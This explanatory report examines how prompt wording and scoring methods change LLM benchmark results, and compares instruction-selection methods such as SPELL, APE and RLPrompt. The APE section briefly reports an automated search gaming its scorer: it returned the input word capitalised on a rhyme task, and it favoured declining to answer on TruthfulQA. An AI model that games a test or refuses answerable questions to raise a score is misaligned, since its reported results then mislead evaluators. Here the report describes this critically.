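- The Language Model Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the complete options, letter and text together.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
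| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B led Falcon 40B by 7.8 points with the original code but trailed it by 3.9 with the Harness. Given identical prompts, the original code and HELM would disagree only when the model's most probable next token is not one of the four answer letters. If that token were "Zygote", as in Hugging Face's example, HELM would mark the answer wrong, while the original code would credit the model if the right letter were the most probable of the four. Such cases were probably rare after five demonstrations that ended in letters, and the two packages' scores stayed within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models tested. Unlike the original code, HELM put "Question:" before each question, which may be why it sometimes gave the higher score.

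The Harness compared the probabilities of complete options, which also depend on each option's length and how natural its wording is. This lowered the strong models' scores and raised the score of GPT-NeoX, which was close to guessing when it had to choose a letter. The Harness template also added the word "Choices" and left out the line that named the subject, so the scoring method may not account for the whole gap. The Harness's developers later changed its MMLU code to resemble the original.

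### A language model as the scorer

Hua and colleagues tested how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each. Four of the models were small and open (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format.

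The researchers scored the results in two ways. The conventional methods were option probabilities for three multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap for NarrativeQA, and a program that recognises equivalent formulas for MATH, a set of competition problems. The other method used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. It received the question, the reference answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the reference answer.

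On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with option probabilities, and the standard deviation across templates was 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives the judged scores a range of 17 points, presumably a misprint for 1.7, because twelve scores with that standard deviation cannot span more than about 2.5 points.)

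Rankings also became steadier. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues ranked the K models under both and computed Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_K²) / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The averages over all pairs of templates were:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
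| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | none available | 0.81 |

When four models are ranked, swapping two adjacent models lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. The average ρ of 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the ranking still changed a good deal between templates. However, with 198 questions and four models of similar size, small differences in accuracy are enough to change the ranking.

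On MATH, scores from the conventional program varied as little across prompts as the judge's scores did, so rule-based scoring does not always exaggerate prompt sensitivity. The MATH templates also varied less than the others, mainly in the demonstrations and in headings such as "Problem" and "Solution".

For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the two methods differ in more than marking, because one uses the probabilities of the options and the other uses the written answer. One template asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that complies begins with "I", so the probabilities of the options directly after the prompt are for a reply it would not write. This may explain why Seleznyov and colleagues found the opposite for the same Gemma model, whose scores were much steadier with label probabilities than with written answers. Their prompts included two demonstrations,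 which made a bare label the natural continuation, and their written answers had to match the reference exactly. The reliability of each method therefore depends on whether the prompt leads straight to the label, in the case of probabilities, or whether the scorer can recognise different phrasings, in the case of written answers.

### What a lenient judge could hide

A judge that accepts wrong answers makes scores look steadier than they are. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a share q of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is a, the judge reports a + q(1 − a), and a true gap between two prompts of a₁ − a₂ shrinks to

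(1 − q)(a₁ − a₂)

If the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers (q = 0.3), a real gap of 10 points looks like 7. But leniency can't explain why the standard deviation for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge fell from 28 points to 0.5. The judge would have had to accept 98% of wrong answers, and it would then have reported accuracies near 100%, whereas Gemma's average with the judge was 90%.

Hua and colleagues also checked the judge against people. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's responses to 50 questions under all twelve templates, giving 10,800 marks. Agreement between the judge and the students' majority verdict, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed least among themselves. The judge could be too generous with ambiguous responses, for example, because the students were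 told to mark them wrong but the judge's printed instruction contains no such rule.

The students' marks also show that wording changed some answers. Only 73% of questions received the same verdict under all twelve templates, and only 52% did on GPQA-Diamond. On the rest, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though the researchers had switched off random sampling. Hua and colleagues nevertheless treat these figures as evidence of stability. Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed that average accuracy can conceal changes on individual questions.

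When a model judges the responses, the wording of its instructions can also change the scores. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings of the judging instruction, and repeated each wording to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself when the instruction stayed the same. Judges disagreed with themselves more when the wording changed on all four tasks, especially when rating summaries from 1 to 5. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that no wording was best across its datasets, and that individual verdicts may change even when the average correlation with human ratings stays steady. The tasks in *JudgeSense* give the judge no reference answer, and judging is probably more reliable when there is a known answer to compare with. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the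 average rank correlation only changed from 0.95 to 0.96.

### Answers that a program cannot read

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured how often a template makes answers unreadable. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times under each of five templates, for a total of 140,000 responses. One template asked for only the answer, one for JSON (a strict data format), one for reasoning followed by an answer, and two for labelled fields, one with markers around the fields and one without. Parseability is the share of responses from which the scoring program can extract a valid answer, and every response it can't read counts as wrong. For each model and task, the Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the spread in accuracy across the five templates, and the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the spread in parseability.

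Across the 140 combinations of model, task and template, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.825. Mehta also fitted a regression that controlled for the average effects of each model, task and template. Each extra point of parseability went with 0.819 more points of accuracy, and parseability accounted for 82% of the remaining variance in accuracy.

These figures concern accuracy under single templates rather than FSI itself, but multiplying each model's PSI by 0.819 gives a rough idea of how much of the accuracy range parseability could produce:

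| Model | Accuracy range (FSI) | Parseability range (PSI) | 0.819 × PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points | 79.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points | 60.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points | 23.3 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Unreadable answers are enough to explain the whole range for the first three models. Part of the relationship follows from the scoring rule, because unreadable answers earn no credit. If a model gets 80% of its readable answers right, each percentage-point drop in the share of readable answers lowers its accuracy by 0.8 points, even if its ability is unchanged. Qwen's 2.4 points must have another cause, although with 200 questions per task, much of it could be due to chance.

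Phi-4's results with the JSON template show how formatting errors can lower a score. The template asked for a JSON object without markdown, a notation for formatting text, but Phi-4 began 85.3% of its responses with a markdown code fence, the row of marks that sets off a block of code. The program could read only 2.8% of the responses, and accuracy was 0.7%. Phi-4's failure to follow the instruction matters to anyone whose software needs clean JSON, but the 0.7% score is almost no evidence of how much science or arithmetic it knows.

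Mehta's set-up probably exaggerates the problem because it limited responses to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for an answer when a template asks for reasoning first. Parseability also doesn't explain all of the score differences, since some templates raised accuracy even where nearly all answers were already parseable.

### How rewording moves the model's internal state

When the answer itself changes, the cause lies inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the probability of the next token as a function of that state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and y the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point,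 gives

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇log p records how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in the state changes. The size of a product of this kind cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so approximately

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the two states are 20 apart, the log-probability can differ by up to 2, a factor of about 7 in probability. Rewording is guaranteed to have almost no effect only if the two states are very close together or the gradient is nearly zero.

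Liu and Chu tested this on eleven small models of up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound tended to switch more often between right and wrong answers when the template changed. Typing errors generally moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, and then by paraphrases.

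They also ran one prompt partway through the model, replaced its hidden state with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability was 2.49 without the intervention, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the gap to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The experiment confirms that the gap arises through the difference in hidden states. Later replacements should reduce the gap more, because fewer layers remain in which the two runs can diverge.

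The account explains less well why the states diverge. Liu and Chu contrast language models with an image classifier, whose states for pictures of the same kind move closer together during processing, and conclude that language models instead move equivalent prompts apart. But they scaled the classifier's states to length one before measuring, so those distances could not exceed 2, whereas a distance of 70 must come from unscaled states. A straight-line approximation is also doubtful over such a long distance, and a high upper limit allows a large change but doesn't make one likely.

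Using a single next token as the output creates a further difficulty. Some of the twelve templates end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the obvious continuation. Others end with the last option, after which the model might well begin a sentence. The letter's probability could then fall even if the model would eventually write the same answer. This may be part of the reason why, in nine of the eleven models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did.

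### Interactions between words

Qin and colleagues look at how the words of a question work together. They start from a score v, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer, and recompute it with various words masked. For two words, the interaction is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its members:

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For a larger set of words S, the same idea gives a sum over all its subsets S′, with alternating signs:

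I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

The interactions add up exactly to the model's score, both for the full question and for every masked version. In practice, a few per cent of the interactions account for nearly all of the score.

In the question about eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" barely affected the interaction of "lay" and "eggs", which went from 0.6242 to 0.6076. But the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which had favoured dogs as the exception, fell from 0.5175 to −0.0594.

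The study's measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity or IPS, takes each interaction that is strong under at least one of two templates and divides its change by its average size:

|I(template 1) − I(template 2)| / ½(|I(template 1)| + |I(template 2)|)

IPS is the average over interactions, which are pairs of templates and questions. In the example, the first interaction contributes 0.03 and the second contributes 2. Any change of sign produces a contribution of 2, which is the maximum.

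Qin and colleagues computed IPS for 50 open models from six families on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.268 is high, equivalent to every strong interaction shrinking to 22% of its original size. Models with a lower IPS tended to give the same answer under more of the templates. Most strong interactions were unstable even on questions where the answer did not change.

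Four factors were associated with a lower IPS. Instruction-tuned models generally had a lower IPS than their base versions, as did larger models compared with smaller ones in the same series. Models that use all their parameters for every token had a lower IPS than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Adding demonstrations also lowered IPS, and the first one usually made the most difference. The results for size and demonstrations agree with the accuracy spreads that Seleznyov and Habba found. All four factors mainly made interactions among a few words more stable and had little effect on those among many.

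Interactions among many words may be unstable partly because of how they are calculated. An interaction of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so small shifts in each can add up to a large change in the total. Nearly all of those scores also come from questions with words masked out, which would never appear in a benchmark. IPS is therefore better suited to comparing models than to predicting how many points a model will lose with a new template.

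## Seven ways to choose an instruction

Ajith and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing an instruction. Four are simple: using no instruction, using a generic phrase, taking an instruction from a public collection, and writing one quickly. The other three are automatic methods from 2022. SPELL picks the instruction whose text is most predictable to a model. APE has a language model write candidate instructions and keeps the one that scores best. RLPrompt trains a small network to assemble an instruction token by token.

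The methods produce very different text. These are examples for AG News, a task in which the model sorts news stories into world news, sports, business, and science and technology:

| Method | Example instruction |
|---|---|
| Null | (nothing) |
| Generic | Solve the following task: |
| PromptSource | What label best describes this news article? |
| Ad hoc | (a question about where in a newspaper the story would probably appear) |
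| SPELL | Which part of a newspaper do you think this article belongs to? (followed by the four sections) |
| APE | classify each input into one of the following categories (followed by world, U.S., business, science and technology, and sports) |
| RLPrompt | Tools undergradCam firmwareCam |

The APE instruction lists "U.S.", which is not one of the four labels. A language model wrote the instruction from a few solved examples and incorrectly inferred this extra category.

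### Four methods without a search

A null instruction takes no effort to write, but without demonstrations, only field names such as "News:" and "Category:" indicate the task. A generic instruction, such as "Find the answer below:", adds only that there is something to solve. Neither depends on the task, so an evaluator can use either one unchanged across many benchmarks.

PromptSource is a public collection of templates and the software for writing them. Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022), in *PromptSource*, describe how it came about. It was part of BigScience, a year-long open research project on large language models, which held a hackathon where almost 50 people from 10 countries wrote templates for existing datasets. For a dataset of paired sentences, a template could read:

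```
If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that {{hypothesis}}?
```

The software fills in the gaps and shows the result beside the original example, so a contributor can check the wording on many examples. Other contributors reviewed each template before it entered the collection. Each template had to use natural language and describe the task in a way that a non-specialist adult could understand. In early trials, templates that did not list the permitted answers tended to do worse, so the guidelines encouraged contributors to list them in some versions. By January 2022 the collection had 2,052 English templates for 170 datasets.

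PromptSource's reviewers checked that templates were clear, but did not rank them by score. Contributors wrote several versions per dataset, and some of these change the task, for instance by asking for a question that fits a given answer. Evaluators have to filter those out, using each template's note on whether it poses the original task. Developers have also trained models on these templates. The T0 models, for example, learned from a subset of them, so they would probably do better with PromptSource wording than with an equally clear alternative. Ajith and colleagues took only the instructions from PromptSource and put them in front of their own fixed layout.

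Ad hoc instructions are meant to represent what a user might write on the spot. Ajith and colleagues simulated this by asking ChatGPT for 40 paraphrases of PromptSource instructions for each task and drawing from them at random. This is easy to do, but ChatGPT was rewording instructions that had already been reviewed, so its paraphrases probably omit the permitted labels or misdescribe the task less often than a hurried person would.

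### SPELL: choosing the most predictable wording

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, started from a hypothesis about training data: a model should do better with phrasing that was common in the text it learned from. They first tried to count exact matches, but only 9 of their 108 AG News prompts occurred in the training text of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They therefore used perplexity as a stand-in. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the standard formula is

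PPL = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)] / N)

If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally probable tokens each time.

The selection procedure, SPELL (Selecting Prompts by Estimating LM Likelihood), has four steps:

1. Write a few instructions by hand. Gonen and colleagues used between 4 and 13 per task.
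2. Expand the set by having a language model paraphrase them and by translating the results into other languages and back. For AG News, 4 instructions became 23 after paraphrasing with GPT-3 and 108 after translation.
3. Combine each instruction with about 1,000 inputs from the task, compute the perplexity of each complete prompt without its answer, and average.
4. Keep the instructions with the lowest averages, for example the lowest three.

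SPELL needs no labelled data, because no step uses a correct answer, but it does need the tested model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't supply.

Because the formula averages over all the tokens in the prompt, a longer instruction can have a lower perplexity even if its tokens are no more predictable. In these classification prompts the instruction came after the input, so its wording could not affect the probabilities of the input's tokens, but those tokens still count towards N. Suppose the input has 20 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, and the instruction's tokens average 2 whatever its length. The perplexity is exp(70/25), or 16.4, with a 5-token instruction and exp(80/30), or 14.4, with a 10-token instruction. The longer instruction ranks higher only because the input's tokens make up a smaller share of the average. However, Gonen and colleagues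 found only weak correlations between prompt length and performance, and almost none were significant, so length does not explain their results.

They tested the hypothesis on OPT-175B and on BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, both without demonstrations. A negative correlation between perplexity and accuracy supports the hypothesis. The gain is the average accuracy of the three lowest-perplexity prompts minus that of the hand-written ones:

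| Task | OPT: correlation | OPT: gain | BLOOM: correlation | BLOOM: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | −0.77 | +6.5 | −0.44 | −12.5 |
| DBpedia (topic) | −0.51 | −5.7 | −0.35 | +1.0 |
| Emotion | −0.30 | −1.1 | −0.48 | +3.6 |
| Newspop (news topic) | −0.20 | +10.2 | −0.59 | +10.0 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.04 | +3.1 | −0.25 | +3.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +0.14 | +1.4 | −0.08 | +2.5 |
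| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −2.3 | −0.20 | +7.8 |
| Average | | +1.8 | | +2.3 |

The correlation is negative in twelve of the fourteen cases, but its strength varies. Perplexity accounts for about 59% of the variance in accuracy between prompts where the correlation is −0.77, and 4% where it is −0.20. The average gains depend heavily on Newspop. Without it, they would be 0.4 points for OPT and 1.0 for BLOOM.

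The paraphrases were on average worse than the instructions people had written. Across the seven tasks, the full pool of prompts averaged about 53% for each model, the hand-written prompts between 56% and 57%, and the three lowest-perplexity prompts between 58% and 59%. Ranking by perplexity improved on a random draw from the pool by 5 to 6 points, but more than half of that gain only made up for the loss from paraphrasing. On AG News with BLOOM, ranking recovered little of that loss. The pool averaged 50.3%, the selected prompts 51.0% and the hand-written ones 63.5%. Applying the same ranking to a larger set of hand-written instructions might have worked better, but the study did not try this.

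SPELL also made results somewhat steadier. With OPT, scores from the three selected prompts had an average standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 6.9 for the hand-written prompts. With BLOOM, the figures were 2.6 and 7.5. However, scores from three similar prompts will vary little anyway. When Gonen and colleagues selected as many prompts as there were hand-written ones, the standard deviation for OPT rose to 6.3, only slightly below that of the hand-written prompts.

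On the study's word-translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words had both lower perplexity and better scores. Among those prompts alone, perplexity and performance were still negatively correlated, but more weakly, so the quotation marks accounted for part of the overall correlation. For each classification task, OPT and BLOOM shared an average of 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate. This suggests that perplexity identifies wording that is ordinary English for both models but misses much of what makes a prompt suit one model in particular. That may be why Cao and colleagues, working with whole chatbot requests, later found positive correlations about as often as negative ones.

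In their comparison, Ajith and colleagues ranked ChatGPT paraphrases of PromptSource instructions and chose the lowest-perplexity one separately for each tested model.

### APE: writing instructions and scoring them

SPELL ranks instructions without checking whether they work. Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE, runs them. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, treat an instruction ρ as a program to search for. With Q for a question, A for its correct answer and f for a score, the aim is to find the instruction with the highest expected score:

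ρ* = arg max over ρ of E[f(ρ, Q, A)]

In the proposal step, the model receives five solved examples and has to work out what instruction could have produced them. The "forward" prompt describes a friend who received an instruction and five inputs and wrote an output for each. It then lists the five pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which the model completes. Repeating this with random sampling produces a set of candidates, 50 by default. A "reverse" version leaves a gap for the instruction near the start of the text and uses a model that can fill in a missing passage.

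To score a candidate, APE attaches it to further examples. Execution accuracy gives a point for each correct answer:

f(ρ, Q, A) = 1 if the model's answer to ρ and Q equals A, and 0 otherwise

The alternative score is log P(A | ρ, Q), the log-probability of the correct answer, which can distinguish between two instructions that both fail. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 under one instruction and 0.01 under the other, accuracy may be zero for both, but the log-probabilities are −1.2 and −4.6. Across 24 tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that execution accuracy corresponded better to performance on test questions, so they made it the default, although they had expected the finer measure to help the search.

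Testing every candidate on every example would be wasteful. APE tests all of them on a small batch first, drops the weakest and tests the rest on new examples. Here is a small run with invented numbers, for a task specified by the pairs hot–cold, up–down, early–late, open–closed and won–lost:

| Candidate | Correct of first 10 | Correct of next 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the opposite of the word. | 8 | 33 | 82% |
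| Write an antonym for each input. | 9 | 31 | 80% |
| Add a prefix that reverses the meaning. | 3 | dropped | |
| Write a related word. | 1 | dropped | |

The run takes 120 answers instead of 200, and APE returns the instruction about opposites. That instruction beat the runner-up by a single question, which could easily be chance, and its 82% is probably slightly too high because it was chosen for having the highest score. On the real antonym task, APE's best instruction was "to write the opposite of the word given", with 83% accuracy on the test questions. It starts with "to" because the model was completing a sentence. Other winning instructions start with "probably" or "most likely" because the model was guessing.

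In an optional extra step, a language model rewords the best candidates without changing their meaning, and the new versions are scored too. The pool improved over about three rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay the same. Zhou and colleagues left this step out by default, as did Ajith and colleagues. As the number of candidates rose from 4 to 128, accuracy increased by less and less, reaching the level of human instructions at 64.

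The title's comparison with humans is based on 24 short language tasks, such as forming plurals, translating single words and judging the sentiment of a review. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, did the tasks without demonstrations. APE's instructions matched or beat human ones on all 24, and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 81.0% for APE's instructions and 74.9% for human ones. On 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, APE's instructions scored higher on 13, the same on 4 and lower on 4. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, the average was 22 with APE's instructions and 16 with human ones. A third of that difference came from one task, counting objects, where APE's instruction scored 44 and the human one scored 2.

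The comparison between APE and the human instructions was not equal. People had checked the human instructions for correctness, but there is no sign that anyone had tested 50 of them on InstructGPT and kept the best, as APE did. An earlier method, in which a model wrote instructions without selecting among them, did worse than APE on all 24 tasks. This suggests that much of APE's advantage came from testing many candidates, which a person with 50 drafts and a validation set could also do.

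One of the 24 results is also an artefact of the scorer. For the task of finding a rhyme, four of APE's five leading instructions told the model to return the input word in capitals or with a capital first letter. The scorer accepted this, since every word rhymes with itself:

| Instruction, in summary | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Write a rhyming word | 55% | 61% |
| Capitalise the first letter (three versions) | 100% | 3%, 7% and 39% |
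| Put the whole word in capitals | 99% | 37% |

Once the prompt also included examples of real rhymes, they contradicted the instruction and accuracy collapsed. A similar problem arose on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. When Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that maximised truthfulness, the highest-scoring ones encouraged the model to decline to answer. With one of these instructions, 95% of answers were truthful but only 22% were informative. A search that maximises a score will also exploit flaws in the scoring, so somebody has to read the winning instruction before trusting its result.

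APE could also refine wording that people had already found. Adding "Let's think step by step" had raised InstructGPT's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. APE searched for other phrases that begin with "Let's" and found a longer one, about working the problem out step by step to be sure of the answer, that raised accuracy to 82.0%. The hand-written phrase had already provided 61 points of the total 64-point gain. On a wider set of 12 reasoning tasks, the new phrase improved on the old one in six.

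APE needs labelled examples. If it scores by accuracy, it needs only text from the model. Most of the cost comes from scoring. In one analysis, Zhou and colleagues scored 250 instructions on ten examples each, or 2,500 runs. At roughly 50 tokens per run and the September 2022 price of 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, that would have cost about $2.50. Using a small, cheap model to write the candidate instructions raised the total cost, because it wrote longer instructions and the instruction is part of every scoring run.

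Instructions that APE had selected for InstructGPT did much worse on the original GPT-3, and those selected for GPT-3 did much worse on InstructGPT. Each set worked well on the model it was selected for, and GPT-3 did better with its own odd instructions than with human ones. In their later comparison, Ajith and colleagues used OpenAI's DaVinci model both to write and to score APE's candidates, then tested the winners on 13 open models from other developers. APE therefore lacked the match between scoring model and tested model that Zhou and colleagues had found crucial, which may partly explain why it usually lost to simpler instructions.

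### RLPrompt: building a prompt token by token

SPELL and APE choose among sentences that a person or a model has written. RLPrompt (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does not require the prompt to be a sentence. It searches over token sequences of a fixed length, usually two or five. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives around 3 × 10²³ sequences of five, too many to test them all. RLPrompt therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more probable.

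Its main experiments used RoBERTa-large, a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides. Sentiment classification becomes a matter of filling a blank:

```
A slow start, but the last hour is superb. It was ___.
```

The evaluator compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. RLPrompt looks for tokens to replace "It was".

The part that learns is called the policy network. It consists of distilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million parameters that stay fixed, and one added module with 3.1 million parameters that training can change. The policy builds a prompt z₁ to z_T from left to right. At each position it assigns a probability to every token, given the tokens so far, so that the probability of the whole prompt is

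π(z₁) × π(z₂ | z₁) × … × π(z_T | z₁, …, z_T₋₁)

During training, the program draws each token at random from the 256 most probable. It inserts the finished prompt into the template, runs RoBERTa on the labelled examples, computes the reward and updates the added module. After training, it takes the most probable token at each position and discards the policy, leaving a short text that anyone can paste into a prompt.

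The reward for one example starts from the gap between the correct label and its strongest rival:

Gap = P(correct label) − P(most probable wrong label)

The reward is 200 × Gap if the gap is positive, meaning the model is right, and 180 × Gap if it is negative. Deng and colleagues chose this form to guard against prompts that push up one label regardless of the input. For example, a prompt that always puts "great" ahead of "terrible" by 0.8 receives 160 on a positive review and −144 on a negative one, an average of 8. A prompt that puts the correct word ahead by only 0.1 on both reviews receives an average of 20, so the search favours it.

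Raw rewards still make training unstable, because some inputs are easier than others. This matters most for the second task in the study, rewriting a sentence from negative to positive or the reverse. The program therefore compares prompts only with other prompts on the same input x:

z-score = (reward of this prompt on x − mean reward on x) / standard deviation of rewards on x

Suppose three prompts receive rewards of 80, 85 and 90 on an easy sentence and 20, 25 and 30 on a hard one. Before normalisation, the worst prompt on the easy sentence has a far higher reward than the best prompt on the hard one. Normalising the rewards within each sentence gives the three prompts −1, 0 and 1 on both. For classification, the program averages each prompt's reward over all training examples, then normalises across the prompts in a batch.

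RLPrompt trained on 16 examples per label and used another 16 per label for validation. These were the average accuracies with RoBERTa-large:

| Method | Six sentiment datasets and AG News | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Short hand-written template | 68.6% | 40.2% |
| Hand-written task instructions | 66.7% | 28.5% |
| One demonstration per label | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 69.5% | 84.1% |
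| RLPrompt, two tokens | 74.4% | 66.8% |
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 75.8% | 68.0% |

(The paper gives 58.5% as the first average for task instructions, but the seven scores in that row average 66.7%.) RLPrompt scored higher than the other methods in the table on the first group, and well above hand-written text on both groups. However, some of the hand-written text was a weak baseline. When the task was to label sentences as subjective or objective, the short template scored 51.5%, no better than random guessing. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, RLPrompt scored 92.5%, almost 10 points above the short template but only 3.5 above the longer task instruction.

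### Why RLPrompt's prompts look like gibberish

One of RLPrompt's prompts for rewriting sentences is "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The reward doesn't measure grammar, so the search keeps whatever raises the score. Some tokens make sense in their position. For sentiment, the search often found intensifiers such as "Absolutely" and "downright", which lead naturally to "great" or "terrible" in the blank that follows. When Deng and colleagues put the single word "Absolutely" before the blank by hand, RoBERTa-large scored 91.7% on SST-2, less than a point below the five-token prompts. It is harder to explain why the string "imentariesariesaryary" gave about 80% on AG News.

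Deng and colleagues tested whether readable prompts could do as well. They repeated the search for the rewriting task with GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion parameters), but allowed only the 20 tokens that GPT-2 rated most probable at each position. The prompts' average perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, and they became phrases like "I love my life (". Their joint score, which combines style, fluency and keeping the original content, was 46 to 47, compared with 61.4 for the unrestricted search. For these prompts, lower perplexity went with worse performance, the opposite of the pattern behind SPELL. The two results are compatible because Gonen and colleagues limited their claim to readable instructions that describe the task, and "I love my life (" does not describe the task.

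The test therefore doesn't show that good prompts have to be gibberish. Five tokens are too few for a sentence that explains the rewriting task. Deng and colleagues also tried three longer prompts written by people. These averaged 53.4, but the best, which simply announced a more positive or more negative rewrite, scored 62.3, slightly above RLPrompt's average. RLPrompt beat the human prompts on average mainly because the other two were weaker.

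More surprisingly, the strange prompts often worked on models other than the one they came from. In these transfer tests on SST-2, two-token prompts that RLPrompt had found with GPT-2-medium scored 90.5% on RoBERTa-large, whose own prompts scored 90.7%. Prompts found with RoBERTa-base improved slightly when they moved to the larger version, from 88.2% to 89.9%. Transfer in the other direction was less successful:

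| Prompts found with | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy with the tested model's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | distilRoBERTa | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | GPT-2-large | 78.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-2-large | GPT-2-small | 69.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-2-large | distilGPT-2 | 65.5% | 72.2% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the structures such prompts activate in large models may be less present in small ones. The last column supports this for GPT-2, where the small models lost 7 to 11 points with borrowed prompts, but not for distilRoBERTa, which lost less than 2 points and scored below 80% with any prompt. This suggests searching for a prompt on a small model, which takes less compute, and then using it on a large one. The study tried this only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

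RLPrompt required by far the most computation of the seven methods. Training a five-token prompt took 12,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step. For a task with two labels and 32 training examples, that means about 6 million passes through the tested model. This took about four hours on one consumer graphics card with RoBERTa-large, which is a small model, but the rewriting task with GPT-2-xl took about a day. The classification reward also needs a fixed set of labels. Ajith and colleagues adapted the code to multiple-choice questions by turning them into fill-in-the-blank items, but left RLPrompt out of their two open-answer tasks. They also placed its tokens at the start of the prompt, as they did with every instruction. A word like "Absolutely" works because it stands right before the blank, so there is no obvious reason it would help at the start.

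### What each method requires

All seven methods can use demonstrations in the final prompt, but the table leaves these out. The computation figures for SPELL, APE and RLPrompt come from the original studies' settings and cover one task.

| Method | Labelled examples | Access to a model | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null instruction | None | None | None |
| Generic instruction | None | None | None |
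| PromptSource | None | None | None, if the collection covers the dataset |
| Ad hoc | None | A chat model, if a person doesn't write the text | One request for 40 paraphrases |
| SPELL | None, but about 1,000 unlabelled inputs | Token probabilities of the tested model, plus a paraphrasing model | About 100,000 passes for 100 instructions |
| APE | Five to propose instructions, and more to score them | Generated text; token probabilities only for the log-probability score | 500 runs for 50 instructions on ten examples each |
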